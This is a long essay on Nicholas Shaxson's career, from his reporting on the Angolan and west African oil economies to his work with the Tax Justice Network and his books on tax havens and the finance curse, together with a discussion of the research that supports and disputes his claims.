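# Nicholas Shaxson's career, from reporting on African oil states to campaigning against monopolies

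## Reporting from Angola and the book Poisoned Wells

Nicholas Shaxson (born 1966) is a British journalist and author who has written about African oil, tax havens, oversized financial sectors and monopolies. He reported from Angola for Reuters from 1993 to 1995, during the civil war, and kept writing about west African oil for another decade. His first book, *Poisoned Wells*, came out in 2007. That year he joined the Tax Justice Network, a small group campaigning against tax havens (places that let people or companies based elsewhere escape taxes, disclosure or other rules at home), which he wrote about in *Treasure Islands* (2011). *The Finance Curse* (2018) is about the harm a very large financial sector may do to its own country. In 2021 he and the competition lawyer Michelle Meagher founded the Balanced Economy Project, which campaigns against monopolies. He left the Tax Justice Network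 for the project in 2023, then left the project in 2024 to write a book on monopolies.

Much of this outline comes from the farewell essay that Shaxson published on the Tax Justice Network's website in May 2023. He was writing about his own campaign, so his judgments of his influence are those of a participant. An author note in the American literary magazine VQR, *Nicholas Shaxson*, gives some independent support for the early years. It dates from shortly before his first book appeared and lists him as a former Reuters staff reporter, a regular contributor to the Financial Times on oil in the Gulf of Guinea, and Africa fellow at Chatham House, the London foreign-policy institute.

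### Angola and five other oil states

When Shaxson began work in Luanda, the Angolan capital, the country had just gone back to war. Jonas Savimbi, who led the rebel movement UNITA, had rejected his defeat in the 1992 elections. For a time the United Nations called the fighting the worst war in the world. Looking back, Shaxson thinks minerals supplied money for the war and much of the motive. He also lists Cold War rivalries, South African interference, ethnic and linguistic divisions and Savimbi's megalomania among its causes.

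Shaxson was interested in why several countries in the region looked poorer than they would have been without minerals. Leaders stole and money was wasted, but this did not seem enough to explain the poverty, since losing a windfall should leave a country no worse off than never having had one. Researchers in the 1990s were describing the same pattern, now known as the resource curse. The term refers to the finding that countries dependent on oil or minerals tend to be poorer, more corrupt and more violent than similar countries without them, though the strength of the link is disputed.

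*Poisoned Wells* traces this through Angola, Nigeria, Gabon, Congo-Brazzaville, Equatorial Guinea and São Tomé. In a Chatham House talk, also titled *Poisoned Wells*, Shaxson (2007) explained that he had first planned an academic work but gave that up because it would have reached too few readers. He built each chapter around one person instead. In the same talk he called the usual debate stale, with one side blaming oil companies for trampling on Africa and the other blaming African politicians for stealing the money. He thought the main trouble was the money itself and what it did to relations between rulers and citizens.

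### How oil money does its harm

Most governments have to raise revenue from the people they govern, but an oil state collects it from a few companies, and the money arrives at the top, close to the president. In *Enhancing the Governance of Africa's Oil Sector*, the political scientist Yates (2009) uses the term "rentier state" for a state that lives on such unearned income from abroad. In Shaxson's account, politics then consists of passing shares of the money down in exchange for support. Underlings compete for access, and ambitious people turn to rent-seeking, gaining income by controlling access to wealth instead of producing anything.

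In "Oil, corruption and the resource curse", published in *International Affairs*, Shaxson (2007) used two invented countries to explain how oil divides people. Agricolia lives from farming and Petroland from oil, and each has a rival North and South. A good harvest in southern Agricolia takes nothing from the north. Petroland's oil income for the year is a fixed sum that depends on world prices, geology and contracts. Ordinary citizens can do nothing to increase it, so any gain for the South is a loss for the North. If the two settle that dispute, the north-east and north-west start fighting over the northern share. His real example is Nigeria, which had three regions at independence in 1960 and has since split into 36 states, with each split creating new minorities who complain about their share. Agricolia's citizens also pay taxes and can demand something in return, whereas Petroland's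 rulers tax oil companies and don't need to bargain with their citizens.

He adapted a second image, a queue, from a sentence by the Nigerian novelist Chinua Achebe. People wait their turn as long as they trust others to wait. If they are doused with cold water, the queue re-forms. But once enough people push in at the front, only a fool stays in line, everyone rushes forward, and order is hard to restore. On this view, corruption depends on what people expect of one another, so Shaxson thought campaigns against individual bribe-takers could never be enough.

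Price swings do a different kind of damage. Crude oil cost about $10 a barrel in the late 1990s and, by Shaxson's figures, over $150 within a decade. Angola's treasury could not plan around such swings, as one with many sources of income can, because minerals made up 99.5 per cent of the country's export revenue when he lived there, according to the 2023 essay. His 2007 article gives almost the same figure as current, citing International Monetary Fund (IMF) data on oil and diamonds. He may therefore have applied the later figure to the 1990s from memory, but in either case Angola exported almost nothing else.

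Shaxson saw the decline of the rest of the economy at Luanda's Roque Santeiro market, where plump chickens from Brazil cost less than scrawny local ones. He attributes this to Dutch disease, in which money from one booming sector raises local prices and wages so that other sectors cannot compete with imports. Educated people went into oil, or into the banking and construction that depended on it, because the money was there. Prices at one market in a country at war are poor evidence for any single cause, because fighting ruins farms too. But the economists Sachs and Warner, in *The curse of natural resources*, found that resource-rich countries tended to have high prices and, perhaps for that reason, to miss out on export-led growth.

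In the 2007 article, Shaxson treats the corrosion of institutions as the most important of these mechanisms and Dutch disease and price swings as secondary. Karl, a political scientist whose earlier book *The Paradox of Plenty* helped establish the field, also called the curse primarily political and institutional (Karl 2007).

Some of Shaxson's national figures fit the idea of an oil curse. Nigeria earned about $350 billion between 1970 and 2000, while the share of its people in poverty rose from 36 to nearly 70 per cent. In Equatorial Guinea, child mortality worsened by around a fifth between 1990 and 2005, the years in which oil production took off. The book's comparison of Nigeria and Indonesia fits the idea less well. According to *A kiss of misfortune*, a 2007 review in the Mail & Guardian, the two countries had similar average earnings in the 1960s, but Indonesia's economy had since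 quadrupled while Nigeria's had shrunk. Indonesia also exported oil, so something else must have caused the difference.

### The Elf affair

Shaxson first visited Gabon while magistrates in Paris were investigating the French oil company Elf. They were finding that Gabon's oil industry, under president Omar Bongo, had served as a slush fund that secretly financed French political parties and intelligence services and paid bribes around the world on behalf of French companies. Shaxson calls the case Europe's biggest corruption investigation since the Second World War. He had his own brush with it when a Monsieur Autogue turned up with an assistant to shepherd him around. The pair seem to have introduced him to an "Air France stewardess", whose attentions he took for a honey trap and declined.

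The route the money took mattered for his later work. The people who designed the system split the flows between countries and ran them through tax havens, so that nobody in any one place could see the whole. The president of Fiba, a bank in the network, told a court that the African side knew only about the official lending. Eva Joly, the magistrate who led the investigation, compared her colleagues to sheriffs in a western, watching the bandits celebrate on the far bank of the Rio Grande. She accused Britain of being central to much of it. This surprised Shaxson, who until then had thought of tax havens as the place where an investigation ended.

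He used the case to criticise the anti-corruption tools of the day. The Extractive Industries Transparency Initiative (EITI), a voluntary scheme, compares what oil companies pay a government with what the government receives. At Chatham House, Shaxson pointed out that nobody in the scheme checked whether companies had paid what their contracts required, and that examining their costs was optional. The scheme also looked at each country separately, so it would have split Gabonese corruption from French corruption and missed the Elf system altogether. When an audience member objected that the EITI's remit was narrow so that it could do one thing well, he conceded the point but still feared a box-ticking exercise. He was harsher on Transparency International, the Berlin anti-corruption group, whose 2006 index ranked Switzerland as the world's seventh cleanest country although dictators kept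 stolen money there.

By the time Shaxson wrote this article, he was doing consultancy work for the Tax Justice Network, and he disclosed this in the piece. The network's co-founder, John Christensen, had phoned him in 2006 looking for a writer.

### The remedy, and what reviewers made of it

In the book Shaxson called on rich countries to burn less oil and to police international banking. His more unusual proposal was to keep oil money out of politicians' hands by paying it directly to citizens. Under the plan in the 2007 article, every citizen receives an equal share, and the state then taxes people on their income. Alaska has paid its residents an oil dividend since 1982. Martin (2007) gives the 2004 payment as $919.84 each in *The paradox of black gold*, a review for Times Higher Education. In Petroland such a payment would remove what people are queuing for. Citizens would get ahead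 by trading with one another, and the government would have to bargain with them for its revenue.

Shaxson responded to fifteen objections to direct payments. He argued that African governments could manage such a scheme because they already pay civil servants in remote places and run vaccination drives. He conceded some ground on the size of the payments, since Nigeria, pumping 2.5 million barrels a day at $50 each, would have less than a dollar a day for each person. Christina Katsouris of Energy Intelligence, who responded to his talk at Chatham House, feared that direct payments would only encourage people to prey on others. Shaxson's answer in the article was that it is easier to extort $2 million from one governor than $100 from each of 20,000 citizens.

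Shaxson admitted that the toughest objection was that politicians would never accept the plan. He replied that the difficulty was a reason to try harder, which hardly answers the objection. He also suggested that a country not yet producing oil might go first, perhaps Ghana, where Tullow Oil had just announced a large find. He supposed that if Angola had paid out its oil money in 1990, Savimbi could not have raised an army two years later. Nobody can test that claim, and it is hard to reconcile with his own list of the war's other causes.

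Reviewers preferred the book's reporting to its proposed remedies. The Mail & Guardian's reviewer found it "highly readable" but thought the household payments were a nice idea that would not happen unless the IMF took over a country. Martin complained that giving each character a chapter left the book short of structure, and asked who would control the international enforcers Shaxson wanted and to whom they would answer. In a review titled *Poisoned Wells*, Ribner, a recent graduate in war studies, recommended the book as essential reading on the region but criticized its rhetoric, calling the line that oil "corrupts and subverts the very essence" of being human in society unscholarly and excessive.

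### Evidence for and against the resource curse

Examples from six troubled countries cannot establish that oil generally harms countries. For that broader claim, Shaxson pointed to a comparison of growth rates around the world by Sachs and Warner (1995), *Natural Resource Abundance and Economic Growth*. In an extended version under the same title, Sachs and Warner (1997) measured 87 countries' exports of farm products, minerals and fuels in 1970 as a share of national income, and tested whether that share predicted growth per person of working age over the next twenty years, holding initial income constant. The coefficient was −9.43. The standard deviation of the export share, a measure of how widely countries differ, was 0.16, so a country with a share one standard deviation higher grew 1.51 percentage points a year more slowly (9.43 × 0.16). Over two decades, that leaves income about a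 quarter lower. Their lowest estimate of this difference in growth was 0.62 points a year. The link remained when they controlled for trade policy, investment, the rule of law and changes in export prices.

This supports Shaxson less than it first appears to. The study would count Agricolia, his healthy farming country, as resource-rich if it exported its crops. Dropping the 11 oil exporters from a sample of 71 countries changed the coefficient only slightly, from −10.26 to −9.59, so the result did not depend on oil. Gabon, one of his six countries, was among four that Sachs and Warner left out as statistical outliers. They also found little sign of the mechanism he ranked first. Countries with more resource exports did have weaker legal institutions, but by their estimate a one-standard-deviation increase in such exports lowered GDP by only about 7 per cent through that channel by the end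 of the period. They tentatively favoured Dutch disease as the explanation, and warned that crude measures of institutions could have hidden part of the effect. Slow growth also does not confirm Shaxson's suspicion that minerals had left these countries poorer, because a boom raises income at first and a country falls behind only if the slow growth lasts long enough.

In *The resource curse revisited and revised*, Brunnschweiler and Bulte (2008) criticised the use of the ratio of resource exports to national income as a measure. A high ratio may mean that a country has a lot of oil, or that it has little of anything else. *The resource curse hype*, a commentary on their work in The Broker, summarises the argument that countries with bad institutions attract little investment, so they grow slowly and stay dependent on commodities. Brunnschweiler and Bulte therefore measured abundance separately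 from dependence, using World Bank estimates of the value of minerals in the ground. To isolate the part of dependence that slow growth could not have caused, they predicted dependence from a country's openness to trade in the 1950s and whether it had a presidential system. They found that dependence then had no significant effect on growth and abundance had a positive one, and they suggested that the curse was a "red herring".

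Van der Ploeg and Poelhekke (2010), in *The Pungent Smell of "Red Herrings"*, found problems with Brunnschweiler and Bulte's result. They showed that the World Bank had assumed twenty more years of production for every deposit, so its estimate of mineral wealth was just 18.3 times current resource income, which depends on how the economy is doing. They also found that Brunnschweiler and Bulte had accidentally used current instead of constant dollars, and that their predictors of dependence were weak. Using data on actual reserves, van der Ploeg and Poelhekke found neither a direct curse nor a direct blessing. Resource exports did harm indirectly, by making volatile countries more volatile, which slowed their growth. Price swings, which Shaxson had called secondary, may therefore matter more than he allowed.

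There was a similar dispute about politics. Earlier studies had compared oil-rich with oil-poor countries and found the oil-rich ones less democratic. Haber and Menaldo (2008), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, objected that such countries differ in many other ways, and instead followed each country over time as its dependence on oil and minerals rose or fell. They found no tendency for that dependence to undermine democracy in data from 1800 to 2006. In *The Big Oil Change*, Andersen and Ross used the same data to argue that this may be right for the years before the 1970s, but that a pronounced resource curse appears from about 1980. They attribute this to governments in developing countries capturing, in the 1970s, the oil income that had previously gone to foreign firms. Shaxson's account depends on money reaching the top of the state in this way, and his 2007 article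 dates the change to the same decade. He estimated that by 2007 the governments of the bigger African producers were taking on average more than half the value of their oil, and over 80 per cent after costs were deducted.

Havranek, Horvath and Zeynalov (2016), in *Natural Resources and Economic Growth*, pooled 605 estimates from 43 studies of how natural resources affect growth. About 40 per cent of the papers reported a negative effect, 40 per cent none and 20 per cent a positive one. After allowing for differences in method and for journals' tendency to favour striking results, they found weak overall support for the resource curse. Dauvin and Guerreiro (2016), in *The Paradox of Plenty*, pooled 1,419 estimates from 69 studies and still found what they call a soft curse in developing countries.

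In an earlier version of their paper, Havranek, Horvath and Zeynalov found that one of the best explanations for why studies disagreed was whether researchers let the effect of resources vary with the quality of a country's institutions. Shaxson makes a similar claim in his article, that oil is more likely to harm a country that was already poor and weak when it found the oil. Norway fits this claim, as do Botswana and Namibia, which Yates notes depend on minerals but have not had the civil wars of their neighbours. These cases are harder to reconcile with another sentence on the same page of the article, where Shaxson sees something "almost deterministic" in the problem.

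## Treasure Islands and the Tax Justice Network

John Christensen phoned Shaxson in Amsterdam in 2006, shortly before *Poisoned Wells* came out. Christensen had been economic adviser to Jersey, a self-governing island under the British Crown in the English Channel that depends heavily on finance. The two met in London, where Christensen argued for several hours that the biggest tax havens weren't small islands, that the sums were far larger than anyone supposed, and that people used havens to escape much more than tax. Looking back in 2023, Shaxson thought a change of career had become inevitable within days, probably within an hour.

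His book on the subject, *Treasure Islands* (2011), gives some of the credit to a 2005 conversation with David Spencer, a New York lawyer who had worked for Citicorp. Shaxson wanted to discuss west African corruption, but Spencer kept bringing up accounting rules and tax exemptions. Spencer argued that the United States attracts foreign money by leaving it untaxed and keeping it secret, so money stolen in Africa can be hidden there.

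*Nicholas Shaxson to lead new anti-monopoly organisation*, a Tax Justice Network press statement by Bou Mansour, says Shaxson first became involved with the network in 2006, the year of Christensen's call. Shaxson gives 2007 as the year he joined, when he took a part-time contract. Both dates can be right, since he could have been involved before taking the contract.

### Two salaries and a garden shed

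Christensen grew up in Jersey and had been interested in tax havens for decades. *Getting action for global economic justice* (Seabrooke and Wigan, 2024) places him in a working group that studied them in 1978 and 1979 with Oxfam, which found the subject too technical for a campaign. In a 2005 article for the London Review of Books, he described going home in the 1980s to find international banks and accountancy firms queuing up for business. He worked in offshore trusts, then for the island's government for eleven years. According to Shaxson, he had always intended to expose the system, and in 1996 he told the Wall Street Journal about a bank scandal. He left for England two years later.

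In 2002 three elderly islanders asked Christensen to help rid Jersey of offshore finance. He told them they would have to take on the whole world, and they held car boot sales to raise some of the first money. The Tax Justice Network launched at the British parliament in March 2003. When Shaxson joined, he and Christensen were its only salaried employees, supported by a group of unpaid tax experts. Christensen kept the papers in a shed at the bottom of his garden.

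Shaxson's jobs were to write a book and run a blog. He often wrote a post a day, many in less than ten minutes. An early target was The Economist, whose 2007 survey described havens as good for the global financial system. In *The Economist goes offshore* (2007), the Tax Justice Network complained that the magazine's journalist had consulted Christensen at length and then ignored almost everything he raised.

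### Escape and elsewhere

*Treasure Islands* sums up what tax havens offer in two words, "escape" and "elsewhere". People move money elsewhere, sometimes only on paper, to escape a rule at home. The rule may be a tax, a disclosure requirement, a banking regulation, an inheritance law or a criminal statute. Shaxson lists several signs of a haven, including secrecy, very low taxes and a finance industry that is large for the local economy. Many havens also deny their own residents the terms they offer foreigners, which he takes as an admission that those terms do harm. He thinks the defining sign is that financial interests control local politics, so customers need not worry that an election will change the rules.

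By this definition, Britain and the United States are among the largest havens. Bourgain and Zanaj (2013) summarise the history in *Un siècle d'évasion fiscale*, their review of the French edition. Since 1921, the United States has not taxed foreigners' bank interest unless it is connected with business there. Britain's part began after the Suez crisis of 1956, when the government restricted lending in sterling and London banks started lending dollars instead. These "Eurodollars" also escaped American banking rules, and Shaxson sees this market as the start of financial liberalisation.

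*Welcome to Nowhere*, the introduction to the US edition, describes three rings of territories around the City of London, the capital's financial district. Jersey, Guernsey and the Isle of Man form the inner ring. The second ring consists of overseas territories such as the Cayman Islands, Bermuda and the British Virgin Islands, and the third of independent or foreign-ruled places with old ties to Britain, such as Hong Kong and the Bahamas. The rings take in money from nearby countries and send much of it to London, along with the work of managing it. They also keep disreputable business at a distance. Christensen recalled that people in Jersey thought of Gibraltar as "totally subprime", the place for "the real monkey business".

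Shaxson argues that Britain holds the important powers over the territories, though they present themselves as self-governing. In the Cayman Islands, a governor appointed by the Crown picks the police commissioner and the judges. Britain can also intervene when it chooses to, as it did in 2009 when it imposed direct rule on the Turks and Caicos Islands because of corruption.

The political scientist Jason Sharman had tested part of this himself. In *Private gains and social losses*, a review that Inside Story republished in 2017, he describes posing as a would-be tax evader in 2009 and 2010 and asking more than fifty agents in 22 countries for a company that nobody could trace to him. Such companies were much easier to get from Britain, and especially from the United States, than from the usual island havens. But Sharman also argued that if the two countries count as havens, it is hard to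 say what separates a haven from a normal country.

The Tax Justice Network responded to this by placing every country on a scale of secrecy. Shaxson and a few others planned its Financial Secrecy Index at a meeting in Nairobi in 2007, as a reply to the corruption ranking in which Switzerland had done so well. The first edition came out in 2009. Seabrooke and Wigan explain that the index scored countries on fifteen indicators of secrecy and weighted the result by each country's share of the world market in financial services for non-residents. A large country with moderate secrecy can therefore rank above a small, very secretive one. In 2013 Jersey came seventh, although it had been among the first places on the "whitelist" of the OECD, the club of rich countries that sets most international tax rules. The weighting makes sense for measuring total harm, but it also makes big financial centres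 likely to rank near the top.

### How profit moves on paper

Shaxson explains profit shifting with the example of a banana company. Suppose its Honduran subsidiary earns $30 million a year and Honduras taxes profits at 25 per cent, so the company owes $7.5 million. A subsidiary in Luxembourg then lends money to the Honduran one, which pays it $20 million a year in interest. The interest counts as a cost, so taxable profit in Honduras drops to $10 million and the tax to $2.5 million. If Luxembourg taxes the $20 million at 1 per cent, the company pays another $200,000. The group still earns $30 million, but its tax bill has fallen from $7.5 million to $2.7 million. Only the $20 million comes from the book, and the other figures are invented to show the arithmetic.

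Tax rules limit this by requiring companies in the same group to charge each other the "arm's length" price, meaning what an unrelated company would have paid. A tax inspector can look up that price for a shipload of bananas, but it is much harder to establish for a brand name or management advice.

The case Shaxson liked best came from the charity ActionAid. In 2010 it investigated SABMiller, then the world's second-largest beer company, and its Ghanaian subsidiary Accra Brewery. ActionAid's *Calling time* describes four kinds of payment:

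- Royalties went to a Dutch subsidiary that owned the brands, £1.33 million of them between 2007 and 2010.
- Management fees, mostly to Switzerland in the group as a whole, took 4.6 per cent of the brewery's revenue each year.
- The brewery bought goods through a sister company in Mauritius, which paid 3 per cent tax on its profits against 25 per cent in Ghana.
- The same Mauritian company lent the brewery more than seven times its capital, and ActionAid put the tax saved through interest at £76,000 a year.

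Over those four years, Accra Brewery sold £63.3 million of beer, lost £3.07 million before tax and paid income tax in just one year. ActionAid estimated that such arrangements cost governments in Africa and India up to £20 million a year. It compared the brewery with Marta Luttgrodt, who sold the brewery's beer from a stall nearby, paid about £47 a year in fixed tax and had paid more income tax in the past two years than the brewery had.

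ActionAid concluded that the brewery would have been profitable without its payments to tax havens, and its figures support this. Royalties and management fees came to roughly £4.2 million over the four years, and adding them back turns the loss into a profit of about £1.2 million. That is less than 2 per cent of sales, compared with about 16 per cent for SABMiller as a whole. Adding back the loan interest would raise the profit a little, and the Mauritian purchases were too recent for their effect to be measured. SABMiller blamed competition, rising costs and a higher excise tax, which probably explain much of the difference in margins. The comparison with Luttgrodt also depends on the years chosen, because the brewery paid £216,000 in tax over all four years.

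SABMiller replied that it followed the transfer pricing rules of every country it worked in and did no aggressive tax planning. According to Global Voices' *Ghana* (2010), the brewery's managing director told a reporter that he completely rejected the report. ActionAid itself said there was no suggestion that the company had broken the law.

### The book's estimates and its reception

*Treasure Islands* opens with figures on the scale of offshore finance. More than half of world trade passes through tax havens, at least on paper, as do over half of all banking assets and a third of multinationals' foreign investment. The balance sheets of small island financial centres alone totalled $18 trillion in 2010, according to the IMF. Developing countries lose an estimated $160 billion a year because companies misprice trade between their own subsidiaries.

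These figures measure different things. A bank's balance sheet doesn't measure hidden wealth, and invoicing a shipment through a haven may not avoid any tax. The shares also depend on which countries are counted as havens. Estimates of lost tax involve even more guesswork. For the three islands of the inner ring, Shaxson takes $1 trillion of "potentially tax-evading" assets, assumes a return of 7 per cent and a tax rate of 40 per cent, and arrives at nearly $30 billion a year. This is right only if the owners declare none of the income and would all have paid the top rate. In *Tax Havens*, a report for Congress, Gravelle (2010) gives a suggested loss of around $100 billion a year for the United States but warns that such losses are hard to estimate.

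Penguin's description of *Treasure Islands* calls tax havens the most important single reason why poor countries stay poor. This is hard to reconcile with *Poisoned Wells*, where the main problem was oil money and its effects within a country. The opening chapter of *Treasure Islands* has no figures ranking havens against war, bad government or dependence on commodities.

Reviewers liked the book. Bourgain and Zanaj thought it filled a gap in economics. Researchers had explained that a tiny state gains from cutting its tax rate because the foreign money it attracts outweighs the tax it gives up at home. In their view, Shaxson showed convincingly that big countries can also attract foreign money through loopholes in their laws. They added that it wasn't a book about remedies. Sharman found it fast-paced and very clear on complicated finance. Penguin's page for the book includes praise from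 Paul Krugman and Jeffrey Sachs, whose research on resources and growth Shaxson had used in his earlier work. The network credits the book with inspiring three documentaries, including *The Spider's Web*, which had about six million views on YouTube by 2023. Occupy protesters held up pictures of the book.

### The case for tax havens

A few months before Shaxson's book appeared, the economist James Hines published an article with the same title, *Treasure Islands* (Hines, 2010). He describes havens as mostly small islands that attract investors with low taxes, good infrastructure and little bureaucracy. He considers the usual worries about lost revenue and crime plausible, but says they often rest on anecdotes instead of systematic evidence. Havens may also benefit other economies.

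Some of the evidence that tax havens have benefits comes from *Economic Effects of Regional Tax Havens* (2004), in which Desai, Foley and Hines studied the foreign subsidiaries of American multinationals. Michel's *Domestic Benefits from Foreign Tax Havens* quotes their finding that firms that set up in a haven expanded their activities in nearby higher-tax countries. A simple example shows why they might. A factory that earns $10 million in a country with a 30 per cent tax leaves its owner $7 million. If the owner can move half the profit to an untaxed haven, the owner keeps $8.5 million, which makes some factories worth building that otherwise wouldn't be. The Tax Foundation's *Tax Haven* cites a 2018 paper by Juan Carlos Suárez Serrato that studied the 1996 repeal of an American tax break and found that closing a haven can hurt the high-tax economy.

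This research is consistent with Shaxson's account of how profit moves, since Desai and colleagues also found that American firms used havens to shift taxable income out of high-tax countries. The two sides disagree about whether extra investment makes up for the lost revenue, and neither has shown whether it does for a country like Ghana. Studies of multinationals' investment also don't cover stolen money or anonymous companies.

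Other defenders welcome the loss of revenue. Teather, in *The Benefits of Tax Competition*, argues that democracies tend to provide too many government services and that tax competition restrains them. He adds that many so-called harmful practices exist to stop countries from taxing the same income two or three times. Shaxson replies that competition between firms gives customers better or cheaper goods, but moving a banana company's profits to Luxembourg doesn't improve its bananas. It gives large companies an advantage over smaller ones that can't do the same. Teather's argument also assumes that governments spend too much, which is hard to apply to Ghana in 2010, where ActionAid visited a village school that was little more than a sheet of fabric over some tables in a field.

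Defenders of havens also argue that big countries are hypocrites who do the same things, and Shaxson largely agrees. Another defence is that havens are well regulated. Richard Murphy, an accountant and early member of the network, co-wrote a paper for the US Senate in 2007 on Jersey's version of this claim. In *Jersey is a tax haven*, on his Tax Research UK site, he republished the paper's conclusions that the island followed the form of international standards but not their substance.

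### A story before statistics

Shaxson acknowledges that the campaign began without much detailed evidence. It had some basic measurements, Christensen's inside knowledge and what Shaxson calls a big and coherent new story about how the world works. He thinks the story mattered more than detailed evidence. He cites the writer Ben Phillips, who asked a roomful of economists to name a time when presenting the facts to leaders had notably reduced inequality, and they went quiet and then laughed.

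The network put most of its effort into rich countries because they had the power to change the rules. Critics called this Western-centred, and Shaxson concedes they had a point. The network also talked about whether tax schemes were fair rather than whether they were legal, because a company's accountants would have the advantage in a legal argument. It took the same story to many groups. Christensen would ask development charities why they worried about aid going into Africa but not about the larger sums leaving it. Some of these charities then ran their own campaigns. The Tax Justice Toolkit recounts that ActionAid printed beer mats with the slogan "Schtop Tax Dodging".

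Seabrooke and Wigan describe methods that Shaxson's essay leaves out. In 2013 a parliamentary committee questioned Google, Starbucks and Amazon about their taxes, and a member of the network in the room texted questions to the chair. BBC radio then interviewed three experts about the hearing: Christensen, Murphy as an independent accountant and Prem Sikka as a professor of accounting. Listeners would have taken these for three separate opinions, but all three men belonged to the network and had agreed beforehand what each would say.

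The campaign used statistics when they were striking enough. Murphy estimated that the European Union lost €1 trillion a year to tax evasion and avoidance, and the president of the European Commission repeated the figure. James Henry, another member, put the wealth held offshore at $21 trillion to $32 trillion, while the Boston Consulting Group estimated $8.5 trillion. Seabrooke and Wigan note that the methods behind some of these figures were controversial, and that the network later began publishing its methods in full.

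### Four policies, and how far they got

The network's four main proposals vary a lot in how mainstream they have become, but Shaxson says that people once derided them as utopian and that all of them are now mainstream, "to one degree or another".

Automatic exchange of information has made the most progress. A tax office used to have to ask another country about a particular person, so it had to suspect them already. Now countries regularly send each other details of accounts held by each other's residents. More than 100 countries signed up from 2017 onward. The United States uses its own law instead, the Foreign Account Tax Compliance Act.

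Registers of beneficial owners record the real people behind a company, who may be hiding behind other companies or hired directors. In December 2010 the Tax Justice Network (2010) was calling for global rules on recording these owners. Many countries have since set up registers, but the EU's Court of Justice struck down general public access to those in the EU in November 2022, and the US Treasury exempted American companies from reporting their owners in March 2025. The network was still campaigning for a global register of assets in October 2023.

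Country-by-country reporting requires a multinational to list its profits, taxes and other figures separately for each country. It would have shown SABMiller's losses in Ghana next to its profits in Mauritius. Murphy drafted the idea in 2003, and both the OECD and the EU have since adopted versions of it. The EU's public version covers groups with yearly revenue above €750 million. The network is unhappy with the OECD's version and in 2022 accused the OECD of undermining the policy. In its 2025 annual report, the network blamed American opposition to public reporting for $475 billion in lost tax.

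Unitary taxation would change the most. It treats a multinational as one business and divides its total profit among countries by a formula, based for example on where it has staff and sales. The banana company's loan would no longer reduce its tax, because interest paid from one subsidiary to another cancels out in the group's total profit. A Luxembourg office with hardly any staff or customers would be allocated hardly any profit. The European Commission proposed such a system in 2011 and again in 2016, but member states adopted neither version. Seabrooke and Wigan credit the network only with getting the idea onto the global agenda, so calling the idea "mainstream" goes too far.

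The network's part in the change is harder to establish. Seabrooke and Wigan think it had a large influence, but they advised it on strategy and raised about €750,000 for its work through joint research projects. Its opponents' accounts may be more reliable. The accountancy firm PricewaterhouseCoopers named the network as a source of country-by-country reporting, and at a private meeting in 2019 executives of multinationals complained that campaigners like these kept them "always on the backfoot". For automatic exchange, other causes look more important. Shaxson himself lists the financial crisis, governments' need for money and later leaks such as the Panama Papers. G20 leaders declared the era of banking secrecy over in April 2009, only two years after he had become the network's second paid employee.

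## The Finance Curse and the claim that a country can have too much finance

Britain's tax havens harm other countries, but they also bring money into British banks. Shaxson thought this made British voters hard to mobilise against them. Campaigners would have a much stronger case if a large financial sector also harmed its host country, and Christensen had believed since the 1990s that it did.

### From Jersey to London

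Christensen's job as Jersey's economic adviser was to keep the island's economy balanced and diverse. In *Britain's finance curse*, an openDemocracy article republished by the Sheffield Political Economy Research Institute, he likens this to trying to reverse an incoming tide. Banks and trust companies drew educated people out of farming and tourism. Money from abroad pushed up house prices so much that even some islanders who earned more in finance were no better off, while others took two or three jobs or left. Christensen called this the Jersey Disease, after the Dutch disease of oil exporters.

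Shaxson recognised the pattern from west Africa and persuaded Christensen to call it the finance curse. They use the term for the claim that a financial sector harms its host country once it grows beyond a certain size. Their first report on it, *The Finance Curse* (Shaxson and Christensen, 2013), described a "country capture" in which finance crowds out other industries and comes to dominate politics. They thought small havens showed this most clearly, but that Britain and the United States suffered from it too. Luxembourg seemed to have softened or escaped the curse, much as Norway had with oil.

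Many of the world's richest places depend on finance, which looks like strong evidence against the idea of a finance curse. Shaxson and John Christensen replied that finance moves to places that are already rich and well governed. They also showed that finance-dependent countries tend to rank lower on the United Nations' Human Development Index, which combines income, education and life expectancy, than on income alone. This comparison is weak support, because a country at the top of the income ranking can't rank any higher on the index. They called it merely illustrative.

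Christensen, Shaxson and Wigan followed with an academic version, *The Finance Curse* (2015). Shaxson then took a couple of years away from the Tax Justice Network to write a book for general readers, also called *The Finance Curse*, which came out in October 2018.

### How a large financial sector could do harm

Finance pays well enough to attract people who might otherwise have become engineers, scientists or regulators. Stephen Cecchetti and Enisse Kharroubi, economists at the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), wrote that it "literally bids rocket scientists away from the satellite industry". *The UK's Finance Curse?* (Baker, Epstein and Montecino, 2018) estimated that British finance workers usually earned about 15 per cent more than people with similar education elsewhere, and 40 per cent more in 2005.

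The most detailed criticism of the idea came in *The notion that the City needs to shrink is gathering momentum*, a column in The Economist about Shaxson's book. The magazine argued that many City workers had trained for finance or moved to London for it, and would follow their jobs abroad instead of starting engineering firms in the provinces. Baker and colleagues cite figures showing that 59 per cent of City workers in 2016 were British. Neither point shows what these people would have done in a country with fewer banks.

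The second channel is prices. Foreign money pushes up the pound and property prices, so British exporters find it harder to compete. From 1970 to 2008 the output of financial and business services grew by about 350 per cent in real terms and that of manufacturing by only about 25 per cent, according to figures that Christensen and colleagues cite. But The Economist pointed out that Britain's share of world manufacturing exports had been falling since the 1860s, and that manufacturing's share of the economy began to fall in the 1950s, when the state regulated finance very strictly. Finance can't have started this decline, though it may have made it worse. The pound also fell sharply after the 2008 crisis without setting off an export boom. Christensen and colleagues say this is because Britain had already lost too many industries. That may be true, but it makes the theory hard to test, since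 they count both a strong pound and the failure of a weak one to produce a boom as evidence for it.

Political capture works partly through money and access. Financial firms and people in finance gave 51.4 per cent of the Conservative Party's donations in 2010–11. In the two weeks around the bank bailouts, more than 70 per cent of those who discussed them on the BBC's *Today* programme came from the City. Financiers also threaten to leave if a government taxes or regulates them too heavily. Christensen and colleagues answer that most of them can't, and even TheCityUK, the industry's lobby group, attributed only 40 per cent of the sector's tax payments to internationally mobile firms. They then count only 40 per cent of the sector's tax and jobs, which cuts its employment from 2 million to 800,000. This is a reasonable way to judge what Britain might lose if firms left, but it understates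 what finance contributes, because a bank that can't leave still employs people.

Finally, Shaxson thinks finance has turned from serving other businesses to extracting wealth from them. Until the 1980s, most British bank lending went to businesses. By 2014, mortgages and loans to other financial companies made up over 70 per cent of it. Large banks also borrow cheaply because investors expect the government to rescue them. By one estimate, this advantage was worth £37.7 billion to just four British banks in 2012. According to Atul Shah, a finance academic who reviewed the book for the London School of Economics, Shaxson also believes that much of what people call investment by private equity and hedge funds is really extraction.

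### Where the comparison with oil fails

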